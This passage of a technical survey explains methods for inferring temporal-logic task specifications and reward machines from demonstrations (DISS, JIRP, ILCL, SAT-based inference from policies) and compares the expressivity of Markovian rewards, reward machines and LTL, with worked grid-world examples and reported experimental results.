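Checking a specification requires the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four actions and two possible outcomes per action, there are $8^{10}$ possible ten-step traces, more than a billion. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compress this tree into a *binary decision diagram*, which merges identical branches and leaves out choices that make no difference. For example, once the agent has touched lava, it has failed no matter what it does next, so a single node can replace the rest of that branch. The diagram grows at most linearly with the number of steps.

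They tested the method on a grid where every move had a 1 in 32 chance of slipping to the left. The task was to recharge within ten steps, avoid lava and not recharge while wet. One of the six unlabelled demonstrations failed because the agent kept slipping and could not dry off in time. They compared eight candidates, including "anything goes", which has a score of 0 by definition:

| Candidate | Log-likelihood relative to "anything goes" |
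|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge and avoid lava | 4 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The full task scored highest despite the failure, and the demonstrations were $e^{12}$, or about 160,000, times as likely under it as under the next-best candidate. "Avoid lava" scored badly by itself because an agent with no other goal would probably have moved differently. Adding it to "recharge" slightly lowered the score, so a stricter rule doesn't necessarily score higher under this model. The diagrams had fewer than 2,000 nodes and took at most two seconds each to build.

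Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also gave both models the single failed trace of the windblown agent, with the success rate set at 90%. Under the causal model, the true task was more than three times as likely as "reach yellow", "avoid red" or "anything goes", while under plain maximum entropy it was the least likely of the four. The causal model can learn from the failure because it multiplies the probabilities of the individual actions, and those actions made sense for an agent trying to reach yellow and avoid red.

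### Turning demonstrations into guessed labels

These methods score candidates but do not generate them. In the last test, the researchers wrote all eight candidates by hand. Searching for candidates is hard because there are infinitely many finite automata, and an automaton has no numerical weights to adjust gradually.

In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) reduce the problem to finding a small automaton from labelled traces, which existing tools can do. Their method, DISS, makes up the labels. It starts with a guessed automaton and calculates the maximum causal entropy policy for it. The *surprise* of a demonstration is the negative logarithm of its probability under that policy. DISS looks for a point where the agent's behaviour was surprising, then for a trace whose label, if changed, would make that behaviour less surprising.

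In the main example, the agent slips into water, visits a drying tile and then heads for a recharging tile. If the current guess is "avoid lava and recharge", the visit to the drying tile is surprising because the agent could have gone straight from the water to recharge. The current automaton accepts that direct route, so DISS labels it as a negative example. An automaton learner then looks for small automata that reject the route, and one of the smallest requires a visit to a drying tile between water and recharging.

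Behavior can also be surprising because the agent took a risk. DISS then finds a trace in which the risk led to failure under the current automaton and labels that trace positive, because taking the risk makes more sense if that outcome was acceptable.

Like the artificial negative examples in positive-only LTL learning, these labels are guesses and may be wrong. DISS therefore sometimes accepts a worse automaton than its current one, and regularly returns to one of the best it has found. It scores an automaton by adding the length of its description to the surprise of the demonstrations, and lower scores are better. The description length acts as a prior against overfitting, since an automaton that merely lists the demonstrations usually needs a long description.

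The researchers tested DISS on the water example, first with two complete demonstrations and no prior knowledge of the task, then with one incomplete demonstration and the knowledge that the agent must recharge and avoid lava. DISS found the drying rule both times, and in the second test it needed fewer than six rounds to find a probable automaton. It also found better automata sooner than two alternatives, one that listed automata in order of size and one that chose the points to change at random.

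The learned automata still differed from the true one, mainly on traces that continued past a certain kind of tile. The tile was effectively a dead end in that grid with a limit of 15 steps, so the demonstrations contained almost no evidence about what should happen afterwards. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that a learner can't discover a ban on lava from demonstrations in a world without lava.

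### Other reasons to prefer a strict rule

A method without negative examples needs a reason to prefer a stricter formula than one that every trace satisfies. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, also compare the demonstrator with random behaviour, but they measure how badly a trace fails. The *violation cost* of a trace is the smallest number of steps we must delete for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. For the formula **G** good, a trace with one bad step has a much lower violation cost than a trace with only bad steps, although a yes-or-no reward would be 0 for both.

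A formula scores well if the demonstrator's violation cost is much lower than a random agent's. A formula that every behavior satisfies gets no credit because its violation cost is zero for both agents. A genetic algorithm searches for short formulas that score well.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried two versions of the score. The first uses only the states the agent visited. The second estimates a policy from the agent's actions, then calculates that policy's expected violation cost. Their simplest test had a good state and a bad state. The action "try" led to the good state 1% of the time, and "don't try" never did. The demonstrator tried at every step but reached the good state only once in three ten-step demonstrations.

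With the state-based score, the search returned "always false", which no trace can satisfy, in 18 of 20 runs. The correct formula, **G** good, had the same score but appeared in only two runs. With the action-based score, the correct formula appeared in all 20 runs because the evidence was in the agent's actions, as with the windblown agent.

The method was slow. In a second test, with a cleaning robot and 77 states, a run with the action-based score took about nine hours on average. The method returned simple formulas, such as "the room is always clean", but never the more complex one that had generated the demonstrations, "keep vacuuming until the room is clean", though both lead to the same behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that IRL could easily find suitable rewards for both tests, and probably faster.

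Random behaviour is a useful comparison only if the learner has a model of the world. Shah, Kamath and colleagues do not use one in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. Each of their candidate formulas uses "and" to join several clauses, built from three templates in Dwyer and colleagues' patterns: something must always hold, a subtask must eventually be complete, or one subtask must come before another. The prior includes each possible "always" or "eventually" clause with 80% probability, and draws the order of the subtasks from a family of structures, such as a single chain or several separate chains.

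Shah and colleagues use a likelihood that depends on the number of clauses in the formula. A formula with $n$ clauses has $2^n$ combinations of true and false clauses, and only one of them satisfies the whole formula. They treat all the combinations as equally likely in the absence of other information, so each demonstration that satisfies the formula counts in its favour by a factor of $2^n$. If five demonstrations satisfy both a formula with three clauses and a formula with one, each demonstration favours the longer formula by a factor of 4, and all five together favour it by $4^5$, or 1,024.

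This amounts to assuming $q = 2^{-n}$ in the likelihood of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, as if random actions satisfied each clause half the time. It is quick to calculate, but a clause that almost any behaviour satisfies counts as much as one that is hard to satisfy.

Shah and colleagues tested their method on a simulated task in which an agent had to visit three of five places in a fixed order and the other two at any time, while avoiding threats. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable candidates. In another simulated task, a likelihood that ignored the number of clauses tended to favour simple formulas with little content. The researchers also tested the method on people setting a dinner table, and report that the inferred specifications were more than 90% similar to the true ones in both the simulated and the real domain. They assume that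 every demonstration is acceptable. The model tolerates an occasional violation, but one violation cancels the support of four satisfying demonstrations.

A demonstrator's efficiency can also be evidence about the task. *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) assumes that the demonstrator satisfies the formula while keeping some quantity, such as the length of its path, close to the minimum. Suppose a robot visits region 1, then region 2. "Visit region 1 or region 2" allows this path, but visiting only one of them would have been shorter, so that formula is probably wrong. "Visit both in any order" remains possible if the robot took the shortest route through both. To learn that the order matters, we need another demonstration in which the robot visits region 1 first even though the opposite order would be shorter.

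The method adapts Neider and Gavran's encoding to propose a short formula that fits the demonstrations. It then looks for a path that satisfies the formula and has a clearly lower cost than a demonstration. For example, suppose cost is path length and the demonstrator's costs are at most 10% above the minimum. If a demonstration is 11 metres long, any path shorter than 10 metres must violate the true formula. A 9-metre path that satisfies the proposed formula therefore shows that the formula is wrong, and the method adds that path as a negative example. As in DISS, the negative examples are paths the demonstrator did not take, but here they follow logically from the assumption about cost.

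The same assumption helps locate the regions. If a path bends to touch a point and then turns away, even though a small change would make it shorter, that point is probably on the edge of a region the robot had to enter. Chou and colleagues express this with the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions*, which hold at a path that no small change can improve without breaking a constraint (under standard technical assumptions). They proved that, under mild assumptions, the method returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations. They also used it on a real robot arm. The demonstrations may be inefficient but must succeed, so the method could not use the windblown agent's trace.

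*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) assumes that the learner knows the agent's reward and has to find a constraint that explains why the agent did not get more of it. The method alternates between two steps. First, a genetic algorithm looks for a temporal formula that every demonstration satisfies and that previously learned policies violate as often as possible. Then reinforcement learning trains a new policy to maximize reward under that formula. If the policy finds a high-reward shortcut that no demonstrator took, the next formula can forbid it.

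In one navigation task, the true rule was to stay more than 0.2 units from red regions at all times and more than 0.25 units from blue ones until reaching a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the method learned a similar formula with thresholds of 0.205 and 0.267. The method violated the true constraints less often than five other methods on all four tasks, both in the training environments and in new ones. It still violated them in 63.3% of runs when a robot had to insert a peg into a hole tilted at a new angle.

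Part of the problem was policy training. Cho and colleagues took one learned formula per task and kept only the runs that fully satisfied it. On average, only 7.8% of those runs violated the true constraint. The formulas were therefore often close to correct, but the policies trained with reinforcement learning did not reliably satisfy them.

### Errors in the recording

In all these cases, the learner knows what the agent did, even if the agent failed. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, consider traces that may be wrong because of faulty sensors or lost data. They use labelled traces again, but replace each one with the group of all traces that differ from it in at most $k$ true-or-false entries. If a sensor missed a robot's visit to a yellow tile, one trace in the group has "yellow" restored at the right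 step.

The formula must classify at least one trace in each group according to the group's label, although the user can allow a small share of groups to fail. Fahim and colleagues search for the smallest such formula by extending the MaxSAT method for handling mislabelled traces. The original method could ignore a trace it could not fit, and their version can also correct it. They report that when the traces were uncertain, their formulas were closer to the true ones than those of an existing LTL learner.

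The groups grow quickly with $k$. A trace of ten steps with four propositions has 40 entries, so its group contains 41 traces for $k = 1$ and 821 for $k = 2$. A larger $k$ also makes each label weaker evidence, because each group then contains more traces that a formula could fit. The method can correct a visit to yellow that a sensor missed, but it can't recognise an attempt that failed because of the wind, since it has no model of the agent's actions or of the world.

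## Reward machines and how they are inferred

The specifications in the previous section mostly assign one verdict to a whole trace. A *reward machine* is a finite automaton that can track a task with several stages and, at every step, outputs the reward used for reinforcement learning.

### Fetching coffee

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use the example of an agent that walks around an office building laid out as a grid. It has to pick up coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any of the decorations. The reward machine for this task starts in the state *no coffee*:

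| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *no coffee* | coffee | *has coffee* | 0 |
| *no coffee* | decoration | *end* | 0 |
| *has coffee* | office | *end* | 1 |
| *has coffee* | decoration | *end* | 0 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and pays 0.

Formally, a reward machine of this kind is a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$ over a set of events $P$. $U$ is a finite set of states, $u_0$ is the starting state and $F$ is a set of final states. At each step the machine reads the set of events that are happening, and two functions determine what follows:

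$$\delta_u : U \times 2^{P} \to U \cup F, \qquad \delta_r : U \times 2^{P} \to \mathbb{R}.$$

A reward machine's state-transition function gives the next state, and its reward-transition function gives the reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a *simple* reward machine. In their general version, each state outputs a reward function instead of a number. A *labelling function* $L(s,a,s')$ maps each step to a set of events. For example, it returns {coffee} when the agent steps onto the cell with the coffee. These labels identify events, not whether a trace is good or bad.

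The coffee reward is not Markovian when the state is only the grid cell. Stepping into the office earns 1 with coffee and 0 without it, although the cell, the action and the next cell are the same. The solution is to add the machine's state to the MDP's state, so that each state is a pair $(s,u)$. A step to cell $s'$ then takes the agent to $(s',u')$, with $u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s'))$. The reward $\delta_r(u, L(s,a,s'))$ depends only on the current pair, the action and the next cell, so it is Markovian. A grid of 100 cells becomes an MDP with 200 states, not counting those where the task has ended, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can run on it.

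An automaton that only accepts or rejects could tell us whether a trace delivered the coffee, but it couldn't pay 1 for coffee and 2 for mail along the way. A plain Markovian reward function is a reward machine with a single state, which remembers nothing. Since the number of states is finite, no reward machine can pay according to an unlimited count, such as the number of visits to a cell. (The next section compares these formalisms in more detail.)

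An agent that knows its reward machine can also learn faster. Suppose it reaches the office before it has coffee. It gets no reward, but it can look up what reward the same step would have earned in the state *has coffee*, and so learn the way to the office for when it does have coffee.

Often nobody has written the machine down. The methods for inferring one differ in what the learner can see:

| Learner's evidence | Event labels | Rewards |
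|---|---|---|
| Its own rewards | visible | visible |
| Another agent's policy | visible | hidden |
| Raw states and actions | hidden | hidden |

In all three cases, the machine's states are hidden.

### Learning from observed rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives rewards without knowing the rule behind them. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) have the agent learn a reward machine and a policy together. Their algorithm, JIRP, uses its current guess of the machine to learn a policy. Whenever an episode's rewards differ from those the guess predicts, JIRP stores the episode as a counterexample and looks for the smallest machine that fits all the counterexamples so far.

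Suppose the first guess for the coffee task without decorations is a one-state machine that always outputs a reward of 0. The agent then happens to deliver a coffee, and observes the events ⟨coffee, office⟩ with rewards ⟨0, 1⟩. The smallest machine that fits this trace has one state and outputs 1 for every visit to the office. Using this machine, the agent learns to go straight to the office, where it receives 0. A one-state machine can't output both 1 and 0 for the same event, so the next guess has two states. Several two-state machines fit the traces, and more episodes are needed to choose between them.

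The rewards serve as labels on the traces, since a machine has to reproduce the observed reward at every step. Finding the smallest machine that does this is NP-complete, which follows from Gold's 1978 result on automata. Xu and colleagues describe a SAT encoding of the problem, but in their experiments they used a faster method, a variant of RPNI that rejects any merge of states that would contradict an observed reward.

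They proved that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if it always finds a smallest machine and the episodes are long enough. For a world with $|S|$ states and a true machine with $n$ states, "long enough" means at least

$$2^{|S|+1}(n+1) - 1$$

steps. With 16 cells and four machine states, this is 655,359 steps. The experiments used episodes of at most 1,000 steps, and the theorem doesn't cover the RPNI variant, so their success is an empirical result.

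In one experiment, a simulated car had to drive across a residential area. On ordinary roads it had to stop at each intersection for exactly one time unit, and on priority roads it was not allowed to stop. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching its destination without breaking these rules, and otherwise nothing. JIRP found an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while two other methods still earned almost nothing after two million. One of them was standard Q-learning with an added memory of which events had occurred so far, which isn't enough to tell whether the car has already broken a rule.

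In a typical run, JIRP inferred a reward machine that differed from the true one. Both machines gave the same rewards for every sequence of events that could occur on that map, so driving there could not have distinguished them.

### When the agent can't see the whole world

The smallest machine that predicts the rewards may not store enough information for the agent to choose its actions. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that sees only which of four areas it is in. It must fetch a key from one room, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in a third room. The reward depends only on whether the agent visited the toilet before sitting down, so a two-state machine predicts it perfectly. But that machine doesn't record whether the agent has the key,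 so an agent in the corridor can't tell whether the door will open.

Earlier methods searched for a single machine that predicted both rewards and observations, which is a difficult optimization problem. Wu and colleagues infer two machines instead. The reward machine predicts the next reward, and a *transition machine*, which has the same structure, predicts the next observation. The agent chooses its actions based on its current observation and the states of both machines.

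The same state-merging algorithm infers both the transition machine and the reward machine. It first builds a prefix tree of event sequences from a fixed set of traces. For each combination of observation and action, a node stores the next observation (for the transition machine) or the reward (for the reward machine). The algorithm merges two nodes unless this merge, or another that it forces, would create a conflict, meaning two different results for the same combination. k-tails instead compares which events can come next. If the traces cover every state and transition of the true machine and contain a conflict for every pair of histories that lead to different states, the algorithm returns the smallest correct machine.

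The algorithm first infers the transition machine, then adds that machine's state to the observations before inferring the reward machine. Otherwise the reward machine may have to model effects of the world's hidden state. On a 25 × 25 grid with 1,000 traces, the inferred reward machine had 2 states with this step and 218 without it.

Wu and colleagues compared their running times with those of a method based on hidden Markov models and one based on integer programming:

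| Grid | State merging | Hidden Markov model | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1.3 s | 104.0 s | 5.3 s |
| 4 × 4 | 3.9 s | over 6,000 s | about 5,500 s |
| 5 × 5 | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

An agent that used both inferred machines learned an optimal policy on the 25 × 25 grid. The method works only in deterministic worlds, where a single conflict proves that two histories lead to different states. If actions could fail by chance, the same history could produce different results.

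The event labels can also be unreliable. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes a method that samples possible event sequences from noisy traces and passes them to ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples. The method alternates between learning a machine and improving the policy, which can bias the data because an agent that always reaches the goal by the same route collects no traces of dead ends or other routes. The method therefore adds traces generated from the machine it has already learned.

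### Learning from another agent's policy

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner does not observe rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) assumes that an expert knows the state of its reward machine and bases its actions on it, while an observer sees only the world's states, the events and the expert's actions. The paper's model of the expert's behaviour is close to maximum causal entropy. The expert maximizes its discounted reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions random, so better actions are more likely but no action has probability zero.

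Consider a corridor with cells 1 to 5, coffee in cell 1 and the office in cell 5. Each delivery earns 1 and returns the machine to *no coffee*, so the task never ends. We watch what the expert usually does in cell 3 after different histories, leaving out the empty cells:

| Events so far | Usual move from cell 3 |
|---|---|
| none | left |
| office | left |
| coffee | right |
| coffee, coffee | right |
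| coffee, office | left |

The first step of the method is to record the expert's policy for every state and every possible sequence of events up to some length. Shehab and colleagues call this the *prefix tree policy*. If σ is the sequence of events so far and $\delta_u^*(u_0,\sigma)$ is the machine state it leads to, then

$$\pi_{\text{tree}}(a \mid s, \sigma) = \pi\big(a \mid s, \delta_u^*(u_0, \sigma)\big).$$

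The observer knows the left side but not the machine on the right.

The second step compares histories. If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two histories, those histories must have led to different machine states, because the policy depends only on the cell and the machine state. In the corridor, "coffee" and "coffee, office" therefore can't lead to the same state. Matching behaviour doesn't prove that two histories led to the same state, since different machine states may produce the same behaviour.

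The third step is a SAT problem. It has a Boolean variable for each pair of states and each event, which is true if the event leads from the first state to the second. The constraints require that each state has exactly one transition for each event, and that any two histories separated in the second step end in different states. The solver tries machines with one state, then two, and so on.

The corridor requires at least two states, and with two, the comparisons determine the whole machine. "Coffee" must move the machine from the starting state to the second state, because the expert's behaviour changes. From there, a second coffee must leave the state unchanged, and an office visit must return the machine to the starting state. An office visit before coffee must also leave the state unchanged.

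The last step adds the inferred machine's state to the MDP's state, so that the expert's policy depends only on the current state. A standard IRL method then searches for rewards that make this policy optimal, considering only rewards that depend on the machine state and the event. The first three steps don't require the environment's transition probabilities or the assumption that the expert is optimal. They assume only that some finite machine accounts for how the policy depends on history.

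### What the method guarantees

Two reward machines are *policy-equivalent* in a given MDP if their optimal policies give every action the same probability in every state, after every history that can occur there. Shehab and colleagues proved that their method returns a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one under two conditions. The true machine must have at most $u_{\max}$ states, and the observer must know the expert's policy exactly for all histories of up to

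$$|S| \cdot u_{\max}^2$$

events.

This length is enough because the world's state and the states of the true and inferred machines, run side by side, form at most $|S| \cdot u_{\max} \cdot u_{\max}$ combinations. Any longer history must visit some combination twice, and cutting out the loop between the visits gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination. So if the inferred machine wrongly merged two long histories, it would also merge two shorter ones, which the SAT constraints forbid.

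Histories much shorter than the bound can be enough. In one test, an agent patrolled four rooms on a 4 × 4 grid in a fixed order, a task that needs four machine states. The bound is 16 × 4², or 256 events, but with histories of up to six events the solver found only six machines, all of them the true machine with its three non-starting states named in different orders. When the researchers put a hallway between the rooms, reaching the last state took more events, and they used histories of up to nine.

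Policy-equivalent reward machines can have different rewards (a later section discusses this ambiguity) and even different numbers of states. In another task, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another while avoiding a bad arrangement. After success, it received a reward of 1 at every later step, and after the bad arrangement, it received 0 forever. The robot's actions could not change its reward in either of these states, so it acted completely at random in both. Because this behaviour was identical, the method returned a machine with three states instead of the true four. When the researchers allowed four states, the solver found more than 1,000 machines that fit histories of the same length.

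### From exact policies to demonstrations

With a finite set of demonstrations, the observer must estimate the policy by counting actions. Small samples can make identical policies look different, so Shehab and colleagues separate two histories only if a statistical test gives high confidence that the behaviour differs. Some of these separations may still be wrong, so a MaxSAT solver satisfies as many of them as possible, as in the methods for mislabelled LTL traces.

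Fewer reward machines fit the demonstrations as their number grows. On a task with three block arrangements, 24 machines fit 1,000 simulated demonstrations, 4 fit 5,000, and 2 fit a million. The last two were both the true machine and differed only in naming.

For a simulated robot arm that had to touch three targets in order, the researchers used a million trajectories. At the strictest confidence level, 1.36% of the separations were wrong, and no machine satisfied all of them. MaxSAT found two machines, not counting renamed copies, and the method found the same two after the researchers used the true machine to remove the wrong separations.

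The researchers also used 200 recorded trajectories of thirsty mice in a dark maze with 127 locations. Limited to two states, the method found a machine that first rewards reaching the water and then exploring or going home, which matches what biologists had reported. The rewards fit the behaviour poorly, though. The distance between the mice's estimated policy and the one the inferred rewards imply was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for an agent acting at random. Allowing a third state did not help. The mice had visited only a small part of the possible state-action combinations, and a mouse may not follow a reward machine.

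### Learning the events too

All these methods need someone to decide in advance which events matter. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), the observer sees only states and actions, so a history is a sequence of cells rather than events. Extra variables in the SAT problem assign a label to each cell, and the solver must find the labels and the machine's transitions together. Reward values again come from a separate IRL step.

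Shehab and colleagues proved that the same length is sufficient, so once the solver has all histories of up to $|S| \cdot u_{\max}^2$ cells, longer ones eliminate no further solutions. Two machines, each taken together with its labels, are now equivalent if they lead to the same policy after every sequence of cells.

One test used a warehouse robot on a 4 × 4 grid that went back and forth between a pick-up point and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. From histories of up to nine cells, the method found 12 solutions, which differed only in the names of states and labels. Each solution gave one label to the pick-up point, another to the drop-off point, a third to the dangerous cells and a fourth to all other cells. The labels only group cells, so a person still has to work out that one of them means "danger".

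There are far more histories of cells than histories of events. For the patrol task, the method found 414 million pairs of histories that the machine must send to different states. These took up about 25 GB, and the method could use only a sample of them. A second version of the method therefore chooses which histories to ask about. It starts from short histories, collects machines that fit them, and looks for pairs of longer histories that about half of these machines send to the same state and half to different states. If the expert's policy differs after those two histories, every machine that sends them to the same state is wrong, which eliminates about half of the candidates. If the policy is the same, the answer eliminates none. Like L\* with its membership queries, this version needs someone who can answer its questions.

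| Patrol task | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 cells | 13 cells |
| Pairs to keep apart | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

The second version, at its larger setting, narrowed the candidates to the true solution and its renamings in 96.6% of 30 trials. When the researchers chose the pairs at random instead, an average of 378 candidates remained.

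In these experiments, the learner had the expert's exact action probabilities after each history. Shehab and colleagues suggest estimating these probabilities from recorded trajectories, as in their 2025 work, but have not yet tested how well the method works with the resulting errors.

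## What specifications and rewards can each express

Standard IRL infers a reward that does not depend on earlier steps. Most specification miners infer a rule that gives a pass/fail verdict rather than a numerical score. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that specifications are the better target for learning a task from demonstrations because they can depend on history, can be combined predictably when learned separately, and keep their meaning when the environment changes.

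### A task that no Markovian reward captures

Suppose a robot goes back and forth between a north corridor and a south corridor. In each one it can keep left or keep right, and either way it ends up in the other corridor. The people it meets don't mind which side it uses, as long as it's the same in both corridors. Of its four possible policies, only left-left and right-right are acceptable.

A Markovian reward for this task would have to satisfy two conditions:

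- Left-left must beat left-right. These policies differ only in the south corridor, so keeping left there must earn more than keeping right.
- Right-right must beat right-left. These also differ only in the south corridor, so keeping right there must earn more than keeping left.

The conditions contradict each other, so no such reward exists. For example, a reward for keeping left makes left-left the best of the four policies but right-right the worst.

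Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this for the mirror-image task of using each action in exactly one of two states. Their paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examines the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal can be represented as maximising an expected sum of rewards. They also showed that an efficient algorithm can decide whether a Markovian reward exists for a given task and environment, and find one if it does. They ran it on random tasks, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks were impossible to express. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

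A little memory solves the corridor problem. A reward machine can remember the side the robot used last and pay 1 each time the robot uses it again. In LTL the task is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{left} \to \mathbf{X}\,\text{left}) \wedge (\text{right} \to \mathbf{X}\,\text{right})\big).$$

Despite this result, IRL can still explain a single robot's behavior. If a robot always keeps left, a reward for keeping left makes its policy the only optimal one. The difficulty arises with demonstrations from two robots, one that always keeps left and one that always keeps right. Any Markovian reward that makes both of their policies optimal also makes the other two policies optimal, so it does not penalize a robot trained on it for switching sides.

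### Goals that need more than a verdict

Yes-or-no specifications do not express trade-offs well. Suppose a delivery company will pay £1 in extra fuel for every five minutes saved. A reward can express this by subtracting £1 for each pound spent and 20p for each minute taken. A yes-or-no specification needs cut-offs instead, such as "arrive within 30 minutes and spend at most £6". This does not distinguish a 29-minute trip that costs £6 from a 15-minute trip that costs £4, because both satisfy it.

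Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that a specification can't encode "run as fast as possible", but argue that we can often recast such a goal as a yes-or-no task. Their example is "win the race", where the runner might lose at any step. If there is a 1% chance at each step that a rival finishes first, a runner who needs 20 steps wins with probability $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, compared with 74% for one who needs 30 steps. An agent that maximises its chance of winning will therefore run as fast as it can.

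The 1% risk has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99. A real race already includes such a risk, but the delivery company would have to invent risks for lateness and fuel use, then tune them until they produced the right trade-off. That is as much work as choosing a reward. The method also depends on randomness in the outcomes of actions. Without it, each deterministic policy produces one trace, which either satisfies the specification or does not.

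### Comparing formalisms by how they rank policies

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms for stating goals. Each goal ranks all the policies in an environment, with ties allowed. Markovian rewards and reward machines rank policies by expected discounted reward, and LTL ranks them by the probability that an infinite trace satisfies the formula. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can.

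They compared whole rankings because an agent in training may never find the best policy, in which case the order of the others matters too. For the three formalisms discussed here, three test rankings separate them:

| Ranking | Markovian reward | Reward machine | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies that use different actions in two states beat two that use the same action | no | yes | yes |
| Three deterministic policies in strict order, in a world without chance | yes | yes | no |
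| Never leaving a state beats any chance of leaving it, and all such chances tie | no | no | yes |

Reward machines can produce every ranking that Markovian rewards can, because a reward machine with one state is a Markovian reward. LTL can produce some rankings that neither of them can, but both can produce some that LTL cannot.

The last row needs some explanation. Suppose an agent starts in a safe room and leaves it for good with probability α at each step. An agent with any positive α is certain to leave eventually, so it satisfies **G** safe with probability 0. A discounted reward of 1 per step in the room, with γ = 0.9, gives a different picture:

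| α | Probability of satisfying **G** safe | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 9.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The value a reward machine gives these policies must change gradually as α approaches 0, so it can't jump from one value at α = 0 to another at every positive α. LTL can express this ranking, unlike reward machines, but people don't always want it. Most people would prefer an agent that stays in the safe room for 1,000 steps on average to one that leaves immediately, but under **G** safe, the two are equally bad.

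Whether LTL is more expressive than reward machines depends on what we compare. LTL is more expressive if we compare which infinite traces each can single out. For example, the formula **G F** goal, "reach the goal again and again forever", depends on the whole infinite trace, whereas a discounted total reward depends almost entirely on the early steps. On finite traces, the automata underlying reward machines can express everything LTL can, as well as rules it cannot, such as "the number of reads is even". Reward machines can also assign different rewards to different outcomes. On Subramani and colleagues' measure, neither ranks above the other.

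None of the three formalisms can express the goal of succeeding at least half the time with no preference for doing better than that. Each one scores every trace and averages the scores, so if success scores higher than failure, a policy that succeeds more often ranks higher. Subramani and colleagues point out that, at least when the number of possible traces is finite, such a goal must violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice, so we could question the goal instead of the formalisms.

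*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three other kinds of goal that can be hard to express with Markovian rewards: those with several objectives, those that involve avoiding risk, and *modal* goals, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. For example, a modal goal might require that the agent always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it does. LTL also has difficulty expressing this goal, because a trace doesn't record what else the agent could have done.

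Subramani and colleagues considered only policies that choose actions based on the current state. Their examples of rankings that a formalism can't express still hold for policies with memory, but some of their other results do not. They did not measure how hard it is to find a good policy under each formalism, and they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general.

### The argument from composition

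Expressive power is only one reason to choose a formalism. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* also asks how intuitive a goal language is for people, and considers reward functions probably a very reasonable choice, though one worth re-examining occasionally. The argument from composition concerns ease of use: whether someone can teach a robot several tasks separately and then put them together. It has five premises:

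1. Many tasks have parts that are easier to teach separately. The grid robot, for example, has to recharge without touching lava, and it must not recharge while wet.
2. Once the robot has learned the parts, it should be able to combine them without further teaching.
3. Specifications have rules of combination with a fixed meaning.
4. The behaviour that results from adding rewards depends on their relative scale and on the discount factor.
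5. Demonstrations of the separate parts do not determine that relative scale.

If all five are true, specifications are the safer choice for learning a task in parts.

The rules of combination are simple if we again treat each specification as a reward of 1 or 0 on whole traces:

$$(\varphi_A \wedge \varphi_B)(\xi) = \min\big(\varphi_A(\xi), \varphi_B(\xi)\big), \qquad (\varphi_A \vee \varphi_B)(\xi) = \max\big(\varphi_A(\xi), \varphi_B(\xi)\big).$$

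A trace scores 1 on the "and" of two specifications only if it satisfies both, so satisfying one can't make up for violating the other.

Adding rewards allows exactly this kind of compensation. Suppose one learned reward pays for reaching a charger and another subtracts 1 for stepping on lava. A short route crosses lava at step 1 and reaches the charger at step 2, while a safe detour reaches it at step 6. The discounted totals are:

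| Charging reward | γ | Short route through lava | Detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 7.20 | 5.31 | through lava |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.53 | detour |
| 10 | 0.99 | 8.81 | 9.41 | detour |

If charging is the only thing rewarded, a reward of 10 leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 1, so we can't tell from demonstrations of charging which to use. (The next section covers this kind of ambiguity.) The specification "reach the charger and avoid lava" gives the short route 0 and the detour 1 in every row.

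### A learned reward that leads into lava

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also give an example of a reward that fails even when no second reward is added to it. They removed the water and drying tiles from the grid, so the robot only had to recharge without touching lava. They then used maximum entropy IRL to learn a reward from demonstrations, with three yes-or-no features: whether the robot was on lava, whether it was on a charging tile and whether it was wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximised the learned reward avoided the lava and recharged.

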